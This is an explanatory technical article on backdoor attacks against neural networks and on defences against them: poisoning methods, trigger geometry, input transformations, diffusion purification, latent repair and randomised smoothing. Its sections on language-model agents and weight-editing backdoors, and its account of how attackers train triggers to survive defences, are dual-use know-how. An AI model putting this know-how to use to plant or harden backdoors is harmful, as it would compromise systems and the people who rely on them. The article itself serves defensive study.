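# Removing Backdoors from Neural Networks with Robust Training and Input Transformations

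## What a planted trigger is and which robustness methods bear on it

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. An image classifier with a backdoor labels ordinary photographs about as well as any other classifier, but when a photograph contains the trigger, such as a small sticker, it returns the label the attacker chose. The trigger can be almost anything a network can recognise, such as a few bright pixels, a faint pattern over the whole picture, or, in a language model, a phrase. Most backdoors in the research literature are attacks, but some owners plant them in their own models as watermarks to prove ownership later.

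Research on backdoors grew quickly from 2017, when a separate literature on adversarial examples was already several years old. An adversarial example is an input that someone changes slightly at test time so that a normal model misclassifies it. Work on defending against these inputs produced general tools such as adversarial training, randomised smoothing and input transformations. A trigger is often also a small change that alters the predicted label, so the same tools might work against it. Whether they do depends on the trigger's shape and size, and on when in the model's development or use the defender can act.

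### How an attacker plants a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who pays someone else to train a network, or downloads a trained one, and checks its accuracy on held-out images before accepting it. The attacker copies randomly chosen training images, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them the wrong label, and then trains the network as usual on the originals and the copies. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner was enough. Across all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the networks gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of triggered digits. A second experiment used American traffic signs and triggers about the size of a Post-it note, and the detectors read more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu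 and colleagues then stuck a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Later work often uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as birds, frogs and trucks. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) stamped a 3×3-pixel checkerboard on 1% of the 50,000 training images, or about 500, and relabelled them all as one target class, say "bird". The trained network classified 94.68% of ordinary test images correctly, but it assigned 100% of the images with a checkerboard to the target class.

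The trigger works because training rewards a network for finding whatever predicts the labels. The 500 poisoned images share nothing except the checkerboard, which always comes with the same label. Nine identical pixels are also much easier to learn than the shape of a bird. In the digit networks, Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer that responded to the trigger. In the traffic-sign networks, they found groups of neurons near the end of the network that became active only when the trigger was present. Those neurons survived some retraining. When the researchers retrained the last layers of a backdoored American sign network on clean Swedish signs, the new network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones, while one retrained from an unpoisoned network scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

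A patch trigger such as the checkerboard has a simple formula:

x′ = (1 − m)x + mt

Here x is the original image, t is the trigger pattern, and m is a mask that equals 1 at the trigger's pixels and 0 elsewhere. All multiplication is pixel by pixel. The pattern replaces the image where m is 1 and leaves the other pixels unchanged.

A patch is easy to spot, and Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, looked for something a person would miss. Their blended trigger spreads a pattern over the entire image:

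x′ = (1 − a)x + at

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the pattern shows. At a = 0.1, every pixel keeps 90% of its own value and takes 10% from the pattern, which in their experiments was a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise. The attacker can use a small a in the training data, to hide the pattern from anyone who looks through it, and a larger a at test time, because the success rate rises with a. On a face dataset of around 600,000 images, 115 poisoned samples were enough for a success rate above 80%. Some whole-image triggers fit neither formula. WaNet, one of the attacks in Gao and colleagues' experiments, bends the image slightly along a smooth warping field and adds no pattern.

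All of these attacks, as just described, use dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned images. Even if the trigger is blended in, anyone who inspects the data will find trucks labelled "bird". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker stamps the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class and leaves every label correct. The network can then recognise a stamped bird by its shape, so it is less likely to learn the trigger. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) addressed this by first making the poisoned images hard to classify, with adversarial perturbations or generative models, so that the trigger became the easiest cue to learn. A conspicuous trigger may work without this step. In a clean-label experiment by Gao and colleagues, the plain 3×3 checkerboard reached 100% attack success with a poison rate of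 0.5%.

Nearly every experiment reports two measurements. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. Inputs already in the target class are excluded because that label is correct for them. With ten equal classes, including them would give a harmless model a score of about 10%. The attacker wants both numbers high. The defender wants to preserve clean accuracy and reduce attack success to the level of a clean model's ordinary mistakes. Even an attack success rate of zero doesn't show that the model classifies triggered inputs correctly, because a triggered truck that is no longer labeled "bird", the target class, may now be labeled "ship".

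Chen and colleagues also measured how often the attack succeeded with a wrong trigger. They wanted this rate to be 0%, because their backdoor was supposed to respond only to one particular pair of glasses.

### Triggers compared with adversarial examples

Gu and colleagues compared adversarial inputs to bugs in models that nobody has tampered with, whereas a backdoor is something an attacker introduces. To make an adversarial example, an attacker takes a fixed model and searches for a change that misleads it, usually on one particular image. A backdoor attacker chooses the change first and then has the model trained to respond to it. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with face recognition. Earlier research had fooled it with patterned glasses, but each wearer needed a specially made pair. With a poisoned model, anyone who knows the trigger can fool it with the same ordinary glasses.

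The line between planted triggers and adversarial perturbations is less clear than it looks, because a universal adversarial perturbation is also a single pattern that misleads a network on many different images, even a network with no backdoor. Once training is over, an image carrying a planted trigger can meet every part of the definition of an adversarial example, apart from how the model was trained. For example, suppose the backdoored network correctly labels a photograph of a truck. Stamping the checkerboard on the photograph changes only nine pixels, and a person still sees a truck, but the network now labels it "bird".

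The main argument for trying robustness methods on backdoors is that if a model keeps the correct label on an image under every change in some set, and the trigger is one of those changes, then adding the trigger does not change the model's label for that image. The argument is valid, so it can fail only if one of its two assumptions is false.

A robustness method may fail to stop a backdoor because the set of perturbations it covers does not contain the trigger, or because the model is stable around the wrong label. The second is a real danger when the training data contain poison, since a method that makes the network stable around every training image will also make it stable around a truck labelled "bird". Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solved the problem of adversarial inputs, because people use neural networks precisely to recognise particular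 properties of an input and treat them specially. That seems right up to a point. The mathematics does not distinguish a meaningless checkerboard from a meaningful beak, so the defender has to make that judgement when choosing the set.

### The size of a trigger

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, which are conveniently scaled to run from 0 to 1. Researchers measure a change to such an image in several ways. L0 is the number of pixels that change. L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single value. L2 is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

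The 3×3 patch changes 27 values (9 pixels with 3 color channels each) by up to 1 each, so its L2 size is at most √27, or about 5.2. A blend with a = 0.1 changes all 3,072 values by up to 0.1 each, so its L2 size is at most 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5.

| Trigger | L0 (pixels) | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch | 9 | up to 1 | up to about 5.2 |
| Blend, a = 0.1 | 1,024 | up to 0.1 | up to about 5.5 |

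These figures are upper bounds. On a plain mid-grey image, a checkerboard patch of zeros and ones has an L2 size of about 2.6, and a blended random pattern has one of about 1.6. In both cases the two triggers have L2 sizes of the same order, but the patch is ten times larger in L∞ and the blend is over a hundred times larger in L0.

The trigger sizes in this table explain much of what happens when researchers apply robustness methods to backdoors. Gao and colleagues trained networks to withstand L∞ changes of between 4/255 and 16/255, or up to about 0.06 on the table's scale. At full strength, the blend is 1.6 times that maximum and the patch is 16 times it. A defence that assumes the attacker can alter only a handful of pixels can cover the patch but misses the blend. The two triggers are almost the same size in L2, but the largest L2 budget in the same experiments was 512/255, or about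 2, and covering both triggers at full strength would take a radius nearly three times that.

### Three methods from work on adversarial examples

Adversarial training changes what the network learns from. Ordinary training minimises the loss ℓ, a measure of error, on each training image xᵢ with label yᵢ. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst version of each image within a perturbation set B(xᵢ), for instance all images within a given L∞ distance:

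min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over x′ in B(xᵢ) of ℓ(f(x′; θ), yᵢ) ]

Here f is the network and θ is its weights. In practice the inner maximum comes from a short search that starts near the image and repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss, returning to B whenever a step leaves it. The outer step then adjusts the weights so that even this worst version gets the label yᵢ. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents the method in this form and requires the defender to specify B first, as a precise definition of the attacks the model should resist. Limiting the size of changes to pixel values is one of several ways to define B. A spatial perturbation set instead allows pixels to move without changing their values, which can scramble a small pattern that changes within an L∞ limit of 0.06 would barely affect.

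Randomised smoothing turns classification into a vote. The defender adds Gaussian noise to the input many times over, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the commonest label. In symbols, the smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

where σ sets the strength of the noise. Moving the input a little moves the whole cloud of noisy copies a little, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the shares of the vote can change only gradually. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned this into an exact guarantee. If the leading class wins by a clear enough margin, no change below a certain L2 size can alter the result, and that size is the certified radius. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they obtained a classifier with 49% certified accuracy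 against every change of L2 size below 0.5.

No other method in this group comes with such a proof, but an L2 radius of 0.5 is small, since changing one colour value of one pixel by half its range is enough to reach it. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) points out that ordinary Gaussian noise certifies only an L2 ball, equally wide in every direction. The guarantee therefore does not use the fact that a patch sits in one corner. The certificate covers the neighbourhood of whatever image arrives, so if the underlying network has a backdoor and the image already carries the trigger, the smoothed classifier may return the attacker's label with a proof that the label is stable.

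Input transformations alter every image before it reaches the network, without changing the network itself. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested coarser colour values, JPEG compression and two more elaborate methods. One drops pixels at random and fills the gaps smoothly, and the other, quilting, rebuilds the image from small pieces of clean images. Their best defence eliminated 60% of strong attacks when the attacker had partial knowledge of the system and 90% when the attacker had no access to the model. They attributed this to randomness and to operations that block the gradient calculations attackers rely on.

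*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) undermined that explanation by reproducing the protection and then defeating it with attacks that approximated the blocked gradients and averaged over the randomness. This result does not automatically apply to backdoors, because an attacker who uses a trigger computes no gradients at test time. The attacker fixed the pattern long before, and the transformation works if it damages the pattern enough that the network no longer recognises it. An attacker who expects the transformation can choose a sturdier pattern.

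### Where a defender can act

A defender can intervene during training, on the finished model, or at each query. Adversarial training takes the first approach. After training, the defender can search the network for triggers and fine-tune it to stop responding to them. Both usually require a small set of clean images. Input transformations and smoothing work at each query, although smoothing tends to need a network trained with noise.

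Which of these methods a defender can use depends on what they obtained from someone else. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) covers the common cases.

| What comes from outside | What the attacker controls | Where the defender can act |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset | Training data | Training, finished model, each query |
| A training service | Training data and procedure | Finished model, each query |
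| A model, as a file | Data, procedure and weights | Finished model, each query |
| A model, behind an interface | Data, procedure and weights | Each query |

Reports from 2026 describe real systems that fit several of these rows. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on a corpus with 0.1% poisoned text, then used only clean data to train them as agents that issue computer commands. The backdoor survived the clean training, but its persistence varied widely with the kind of trigger. With one kind, the largest model (4 billion parameters) carried out the planted action at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. With another kind, it did so on 10.5%. After pretraining, the poisoned models scored within one point of unpoisoned models on benchmarks.

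Backdoors can also enter through finished models. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists fine-tuned models on public hubs as possible carriers. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security report, warns that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Ordinary testing gives little protection because backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, which is why Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls detection inherently challenging.

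An attacker can also plant a backdoor without training, by editing the model's weights directly. Gu and colleagues had already considered an attacker who sets weights by hand. In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues showed in *Lazare, veni foras* that this works on language-model agents, editing fewer than ten neurons of a finished model. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. It requires write access to the stored weights, which an attacker could get through a compromised account or development pipeline.

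Zeng and colleagues also report a detector that inspects the weights without needing a clean copy. It flagged 91.4% of edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. Those error rates are tolerable for checking a single suspicious file but poor for screening a hub. If one model in 1,000 were edited, the detector would wrongly flag about 97 clean ones. Pogorelec quotes one of the researchers as saying that reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the unmodified originals.

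Defences applied during training come too early to stop a backdoor that is added by editing the finished weights. Even if a developer filters the data perfectly and trains against the worst perturbations in a well-chosen set, a later edit can undo the benefit. The remaining defences act on the finished model or on the query, and someone who can access the model only through another company's interface can act only on the query.

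## Shrinking, flipping and cleaning the input image before classification

A customer who can only send images to someone else's model can still alter each image before sending it. Whether that stops a backdoor depends on how closely the trigger has to match the one in the training data. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 to respond to a 3×3 black-and-grey square in the bottom right corner, then tested them with the square in other places. Moving it by two or three pixels cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the grey pixels also cut the rate steeply, but brightening them made no difference.

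The way Li and colleagues built their training data probably explains much of this sensitivity. They first shifted the training photographs at random by up to four pixels, a routine way to teach a network to recognise an object wherever it appears. They stamped the square on afterwards, so it was always in the same position while the positions of the trucks and birds varied.

### Flip and ShrinkPad

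The defender does not know where the trigger is, so Li and colleagues proposed moving the contents of the whole image. Their first method, Flip, mirrors the image left to right, which shifts the square from the bottom right corner to the bottom left.

ShrinkPad first shrinks the 32×32 image by a few pixels, say to 28×28, computing each new pixel as a weighted average of neighbouring old ones. It then places the smaller image at a random position inside a 32×32 frame and fills the remaining border with black. Shrinking blurs the edges of the square and reduces it to about 2.6 pixels across. The random placement usually moves the square as well, because only one of the 25 possible positions for a 28×28 image leaves it in its corner. If the image shrinks by only two pixels, there are nine positions, so the square stays in its corner about 11% of the time.

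The measured success rates roughly match this arithmetic. The table shows them for ResNet-34, a standard image classifier. The number after ShrinkPad is the shrinkage in pixels, and the last three rows are from a counter-test described below.

| Attack success rate (%) | No defence | Flip | ShrinkPad-2 | ShrinkPad-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 0.8 | 14.9 | 1.5 |
| Blended | 100 | 0.8 | 18.2 | 1.8 |
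| Label-consistent | 98.7 | 98.8 | 24.2 | 4.8 |
| BadNets, transformed in training | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Blended, transformed in training | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Label-consistent, transformed in training | 96.4 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 98.7 |

Flip lowered clean accuracy on this network by less than one percentage point. ShrinkPad-4 lowered it by about three points, for example from 94.1% to 91.4% on the BadNets model. On a second network, VGG-19, ShrinkPad-4 lowered clean accuracy by up to 4.3 points, and ShrinkPad-2 was much less reliable, as the label-consistent attack still succeeded 67.1% of the time.

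Flip failed completely against the label-consistent attack because that attack's trigger is symmetric. Flipping the image leaves the same pattern in the same place, so the trigger the network learned is still there. ShrinkPad avoids this problem because a random shift and a change of size alter any pattern of a few pixels.

"Blended" in this experiment means the small square at 20% opacity, so the row is weak evidence about a blend that covers the whole picture. In a separate test closer to that case, Li and colleagues used a universal adversarial perturbation, a layer of noise over the entire image, as the trigger. Flip reduced its success rate on ResNet-34 to 0.7% and ShrinkPad-4 to 6.2%, so a whole-image trigger can also depend on exact alignment.

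Transformations that leave every pixel in its place worked poorly as defenses. Random changes of hue, contrast, brightness or saturation left the success rates of all three attacks above 92%, and Gaussian noise ruined accuracy on clean images before it affected the triggers.

These transformations don't change the network's weights, so the backdoor is still there. Li and colleagues traced which internal channels mattered most for each prediction, and found that they were nearly the same for a triggered image after ShrinkPad as for a clean image. The transformed trigger does not activate the backdoor. Anyone who runs the model without the transformation, whether on the same system or another, still gets the attacker's label for triggered images.

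### Triggers that survive the transformation

Li and colleagues then modified the attack to withstand these defences. After stamping the trigger on the poisoned images, they randomly flipped, shrank (by up to four pixels) and padded those images during training. They did the same to the clean training images, because otherwise the black border could have become a trigger. The lower half of the table shows that the defences then did almost nothing to stop the attack.

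A defender can respond by shrinking further. When Li and colleagues shrank test images by more than the attacker's four-pixel maximum, the attack's success rate dropped sharply again. But the attacker can raise that maximum too. This weakens the attack when poisoned images are scarce, because the network has to learn more versions of the trigger from the same number of examples. The label-consistent attack, which used the fewest poisoned images, weakened as the range of transformations grew, while the two attacks with plenty of poisoned images did not.

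In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, a shorter version of the study, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) concede that a known transformation is easy to train against, but add that an attacker usually doesn't know which one the defender uses. Keeping the choice secret is weak protection, because few transformations preserve accuracy and take little compute, and an attacker can train on all of them. An attacker who wants a sticker to work on a real road sign needs this robustness anyway. When the researchers printed images containing the trigger and photographed them from different distances, the ordinary trigger failed and the one trained with transformations worked. The same training also makes the trigger resistant to ShrinkPad.

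Later tests confirm the weakness and show that ShrinkPad can also greatly reduce accuracy on clean images. In *SemPurify*, Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) ran ShrinkPad against the transformation-resistant patch on CIFAR-10, and 91.1% of attacks still succeeded. On Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, ShrinkPad raised the attack's success rate from 69.1% to 85.3%. On the ordinary BadNets model for CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 88.4% to 58.0%, far more than the original three-point drop. In *Lite-BD*, Miah and Bi (2026) report a similar fall on CIFAR-10, from 93.3% to 69.6% on average over ten attacks. On German traffic signs, clean accuracy with ShrinkPad was only 8.2%.

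Differences in training probably account for part of this gap. Of the five backdoored CIFAR-10 models that Yu and colleagues tested, only one had nearly the same clean accuracy under ShrinkPad (91.5%, down from 94.6%). Its attacker had trained it with random transformations, and its backdoor also survived. This suggests that ShrinkPad lowers clean accuracy unless the network was trained on shifted and shrunken images, but that such training may also have included shifted triggers, which would help the backdoor survive. The original experiment avoided this problem because the photographs were shifted during training while the trigger stayed in place.

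Li, Ya and colleagues (2023), in *BackdoorBox*, a software toolkit for such experiments, point out that most existing code adds the trigger after the other training transformations. This order suits an attacker who controls the training code. It is less natural for one who only supplies poisoned data, since the developer's random crops and flips would then move the trigger together with the picture. Published success rates for Flip and ShrinkPad may therefore be too favourable for poisoned datasets, where ordinary training could make the trigger resistant to these defences without any effort by the attacker.

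Two related methods draw on data augmentation, the standard practice of varying training images at random. DeepSweep (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) uses augmentation operations to transform test images. Like ShrinkPad, it runs into difficulty if the attacker can guess the operations. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2021) instead apply strong augmentation while training from scratch, to prevent the backdoor from forming. One of their tools, CutMix, pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to the areas. Sometimes the rectangle covers the trigger. Otherwise, the trigger appears with a label that is only partly the attacker's, which makes it a less reliable cue. Borgnia and colleagues report no trade-off in accuracy, but the method cannot help someone who receives a finished model.

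### Repainting the image with a generative model

ShrinkPad degrades the whole image to disrupt the few pixels that form the trigger. More elaborate methods also degrade all or part of the image, but then use a generative model to restore what a normal photograph would contain there.

BDMAE cleans only the small regions of an image that might hold a trigger. It finds them with a masked autoencoder, a network that fills in hidden parts of an image, and replaces them with the network's prediction. This works well against patch triggers and leaves most of the image unchanged. It helps little when the trigger covers everything, because there is no clean surrounding area from which to restore the image.

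Shi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, introduced a method called ZIP that treats the entire image. It relies on a diffusion model, which generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Left to itself, such a model would produce an arbitrary picture, so ZIP guides it with a blurred copy of the input. Let A stand for the blur, for instance replacing each block of pixels by its average, and let A⁺ stand for stretching the result back to full size. Any image x then splits into two parts:

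x = A⁺Ax + (x − A⁺Ax)

The first part is the coarse picture that remains after blurring, and the second is the fine detail that blurring removes. At each step, ZIP steers the coarse part of the emerging picture towards that of the blurred input, and the diffusion model generates the fine part. The model learned from ordinary photographs, which almost never contain a small mosaic of random pixels, so it fills in fur, sky or metal instead of the trigger.

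If p is the trigger, the blurred input contains A(x + p), so the coarse part of the guidance includes a remnant of the trigger, A⁺Ap. Perfect cleaning would subtract this term, but the defender does not know p. Shi and colleagues leave it out, arguing that it has little weight in the early steps, that triggers are usually faint compared with the image, and that a suitable blur shrinks them further. They adjust the later steps, where the remnant matters more.

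An attacker can violate these assumptions about the trigger. Suppose the blur averages blocks of 4×4 pixels. A 2×2 patch fills at most a quarter of a block, so most of the average still comes from the photograph. A 6×6 patch in the corner fills one block completely, so the guidance there is only the trigger's average colour. A smooth pattern over the whole image passes through the blur almost unchanged.

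The experimental results fit this account. In Yu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, ZIP reduced the success rate of a 2×2 patch from 100% to 0.9%, but in Miah and Bi's tests on the same dataset, a 6×6 patch still succeeded 100% of the time. Miah and Bi suspect that the diffusion model reconstructed the patch. The LF attack, whose trigger varies smoothly across the image, still had a 74.8% success rate after ZIP. *BadToken* (2025) describes a similar failure on LLaVA, a model that writes descriptions of images. Patch triggers were still recognisable in the purified images and still activated the backdoor. *BDFirewall* (2025) attributes ZIP's failures to its treating every kind of trigger the same way.

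Some competing methods adapt their processing to the image. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) describes SampDetox as adding light noise to the whole image to suppress faint triggers, then comparing structure to find visible ones and adding much heavier noise there. A diffusion model then cleans the image. The recommended settings are 20 noise steps for the whole image and 120 for the suspicious regions. DataElixir first tries to identify poisoned images and purifies only those. SemPurify, the method of Yu and colleagues, blurs every image but guides the restoration with a description of its content. A separate tagging model lists the picture's contents ("church", "tower", "sky"), and a text-to-image model uses the tags and some finer visual features to fill in the detail. In one example, a patch made the backdoored classifier classify a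 church as a dog, but no tag mentioned a dog. This guidance depends on a tagging model that the attacker has not tampered with.

Yu and colleagues compared all of these methods. The table's first four columns give attack success rates on CIFAR-10, where nearly every attack succeeded without a defence. The fifth column gives the share of triggered images that the model assigned to their true class, averaged over five attacks. The researchers measured the time per image on larger photographs.

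| Defence | 2×2 patch (%) | Transformation-resistant patch (%) | Blended cartoon (%) | WaNet (%) | Triggered images classified correctly (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad | 2.9 | 91.1 | 1.6 | 13.2 | 43.5 | 0.005 |
| BDMAE | 0.7 | 16.1 | 97.0 | 57.3 | 45.9 | 0.21 |
| ZIP | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 9.1 | 71.7 | 1.04 |
| DataElixir | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 68.9 | 15.3 |
| SampDetox | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 74.5 | 12.2 |
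| SemPurify | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 85.0 | 0.51 |

The second column gives the strongest evidence for generative cleaning. A patch trained to survive flips and shifts does not necessarily survive repainting. The fifth column shows the drawback of repainting, which attack success rates do not measure. The diffusion model invents plausible details that are sometimes wrong. ZIP reduced average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.4% to 75.7%, and to 58.8% on the WaNet model. In sample pictures with a blended trigger, ZIP altered people, parachutes and statues. DataElixir changed the details of a face. Such errors may not matter when a system has to tell a truck from a bird, but they could when it has to recognise a person.

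The ranking is also unstable. On Imagenette, an attack that blends random noise over the whole image still succeeded 96.7% of the time after DataElixir and 97.7% after SampDetox, but only 4.6% after ZIP. A clean-label trigger in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) still succeeded 51% to 82% of the time, depending on the dataset, after DataElixir purified the data.

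Miah and Bi argue that most of the benefit comes from damaging the image, and that repairing it with diffusion takes a lot of computation. They tried ten pairs of a transformation and its approximate inverse, such as blurring and sharpening, and found that shrinking an image and enlarging it again disrupted triggers most. Lite-BD shrinks the image, then enlarges it with a super-resolution network, which adds realistic detail. If the model's label does not change, Lite-BD removes one band of spatial frequencies at a time, from coarse patterns to fine ones, and checks whether the label changes. After the first stage alone, LF still had a 94% success rate and SIG, which overlays a periodic signal on the image, had 95%. Adding the second stage reduced these rates to 11% and 23%. Over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 7.2% with Lite-BD and 40.4% with ZIP. Lite-BD took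 0.05 seconds per image, and ZIP took 1.7 seconds.

The main experiments in *SemPurify* and *Lite-BD* omit the test that Flip and ShrinkPad failed. An attacker could run the poisoned training images through the cleaning method before training, so that the network learns whatever is left of the trigger. This would take more computation than a random flip, but the attacker only has to do it once. Until someone tests this, the low attack success rates in these comparisons apply only to attackers who did not prepare for the defence.

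### Repairing the network's internal signal

Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, leave the image alone and correct what happens to it inside the network. Each layer turns the image into a long list of numbers, its latent representation. They found that adding a given trigger tends to shift this list by about the same amount in the same direction, whatever the photograph shows. If h is the representation at some layer and b is the typical shift, the repair is a subtraction:

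h′ = h − b

The rest of the network then continues from h′. As with ShrinkPad, the weights stay as they are.

To test the idea under ideal conditions, the researchers computed b from 100 pairs of images with and without the trigger. In 10 of 21 combinations of attack, dataset and network, subtracting b at the best layer brought accuracy on triggered images to within one point of clean accuracy. The best layer depended heavily on the attack. WaNet's warp could be corrected in the middle of the network. For InputAware, which uses a different trigger for every image, subtraction worked best at the last of the five layers tested.

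A real defender does not have such pairs, so FIRE, the practical version, starts with 100 clean images and a stream of inputs that another system has flagged as triggered. It estimates b in two ways and averages the results. The first estimate is the difference between the average flagged image and the average clean image, measured in the latent representation. The second is the difference between the flagged images and blurred, recoloured copies of them. This assumes that blurring harms the trigger more than the object. Both estimates improve as more flagged images arrive.

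The next table shows the share of triggered images that one CIFAR-10 network assigned to their true class with each defence. Without a defence, the share was below 6% for every attack.

| Attack | ShrinkPad (%) | ZIP (%) | FIRE, first image (%) | FIRE, tenth image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 67.4 | 27.2 | 22.6 | 86.2 |
| Blended (whole image) | 33.8 | 45.0 | 25.4 | 64.0 |
| Blind (planted through the training loss) | 26.9 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 69.8 |
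| Bpp (reduced colour depth) | 75.9 | 63.2 | 29.4 | 78.2 |
| FTrojan (frequency pattern) | 78.9 | 61.0 | 29.4 | 67.7 |
| InputAware (varies by image) | 62.4 | 40.2 | 24.6 | 72.1 |
| WaNet (warp) | 65.6 | 33.6 | 17.6 | 71.4 |
| Time per image | 3 ms | about 1,400 ms | 12–17 ms | 12–17 ms |

ShrinkPad, the oldest and simplest method, beat ZIP on six of the seven attacks in about one five-hundredth of the time. It also beat FIRE on every attack when FIRE had only one image to learn from, but by the tenth image FIRE did better on every attack except FTrojan. ShrinkPad was much less dependable on traffic signs, where it restored 91.7% of the FTrojan images but only 4.1% of the blended ones. FIRE was uneven there too, with its accuracy falling between the first image and the tenth for three of the seven attacks.

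FIRE has two advantages in this comparison. It reads and alters the network's internal values, whereas ShrinkPad and ZIP need no such access and can be used by a customer who reaches the model only through an interface. FIRE also runs on images already flagged as probably triggered, information the other two methods don't use. It works through the layers in order and returns the first repaired label that differs from the original. This gives a triggered image a chance of getting the right label, but when the detector has flagged a clean image by mistake, FIRE is designed to replace a label that was probably correct.

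Ahlers and colleagues tested imperfect detection. When 20% of the flagged images were clean, FIRE's average accuracy at the tenth image fell only from 72.8% to 68.5%. The proportion of clean images could be far higher in practice. If one image in 1,000 carries a trigger and the detector wrongly flags 1% of clean images, about ten clean images enter the stream for every triggered one.

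## Adding random noise: randomised smoothing against triggers

Randomised smoothing classifies an image by majority vote over noisy copies of it. It comes with a proof, unlike the cleaning methods described so far, some of which attackers can beat by preparing for them. The simplest way to use it against backdoors is to smooth a trained model that may already contain one. Another approach takes much more computation because it also adds noise to the training data and trains hundreds or thousands of models, so that the proof covers the poisoning as well.

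### The certified radius

Cohen and colleagues calculate the certified radius R from p, the share of noisy copies that receive the leading label:

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations. A bare majority gives no protection because Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. The 3×3 patch on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 size of up to 5.2, so it can lie far outside the certified radius.

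Drawing more noisy copies does not close this gap. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 5.2 would require that only about one copy in 10²⁵ received a different label, which sampling cannot establish. Even if 100,000 copies all received the same label, the defender could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 1.9. Reaching 5.2 by adding noise instead, with p still at 0.99, would require a σ of 2.2. That is more than twice the full range from black to white, and very little of the photograph would remain recognisable.

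The formula is useful for smaller triggers. If a clean photograph has a certified radius of 1.16, no trigger with an L2 norm below 1.16 can change its smoothed label, no matter how the attacker trained the model.

### Why noise may not drown out a trigger

A certificate is a worst-case guarantee, so noise could in principle disable triggers larger than the certified radius. A simple model shows why it often does not. Imagine that the network detects the trigger with a linear score:

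s(x) = v · x

The vector v is the change that the trigger makes, scaled to length 1. Adding a trigger of L2 size 5.2 therefore raises the score by 5.2. Adding noise with σ = 0.5 to every pixel value shifts the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of only 0.5, however many pixels the image has.

The noise has an L2 size of about 28 on a CIFAR-10 image, much larger than the trigger's, but it is spread over 3,072 independent directions, and only one of them affects the detector. If the detector responds whenever the score rises by more than 2.6, half the trigger's effect, the noise hides the trigger in about one copy in ten million. For a checkerboard on a mid-grey background, whose L2 size is 2.6, the noise hides the trigger in about 0.5% of copies, with the threshold again set at half the trigger's effect. Majority voting then overrides the few copies in which the trigger is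 hidden.

A real network is not an ideal detector, and the photograph's own content also affects the score, but the calculation fits the finding by Li and colleagues that Gaussian noise ruined accuracy on clean images before it affected the triggers. It also suggests that spreading a trigger over the whole image does not make it easier to mask with noise, because the score depends on the trigger's L2 norm and not on how many pixels it covers.

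### Stable predictions of the wrong label

Randomised smoothing can still certify the label the attacker chose. Suppose a network labels 99% of the noisy copies of a clean truck "truck", and 99% of the noisy copies of the same truck with a checkerboard "bird". Both images then have a certified radius of 1.16. The two certificates do not conflict, because the images are up to 5.2 apart and the certified regions around them need not overlap.

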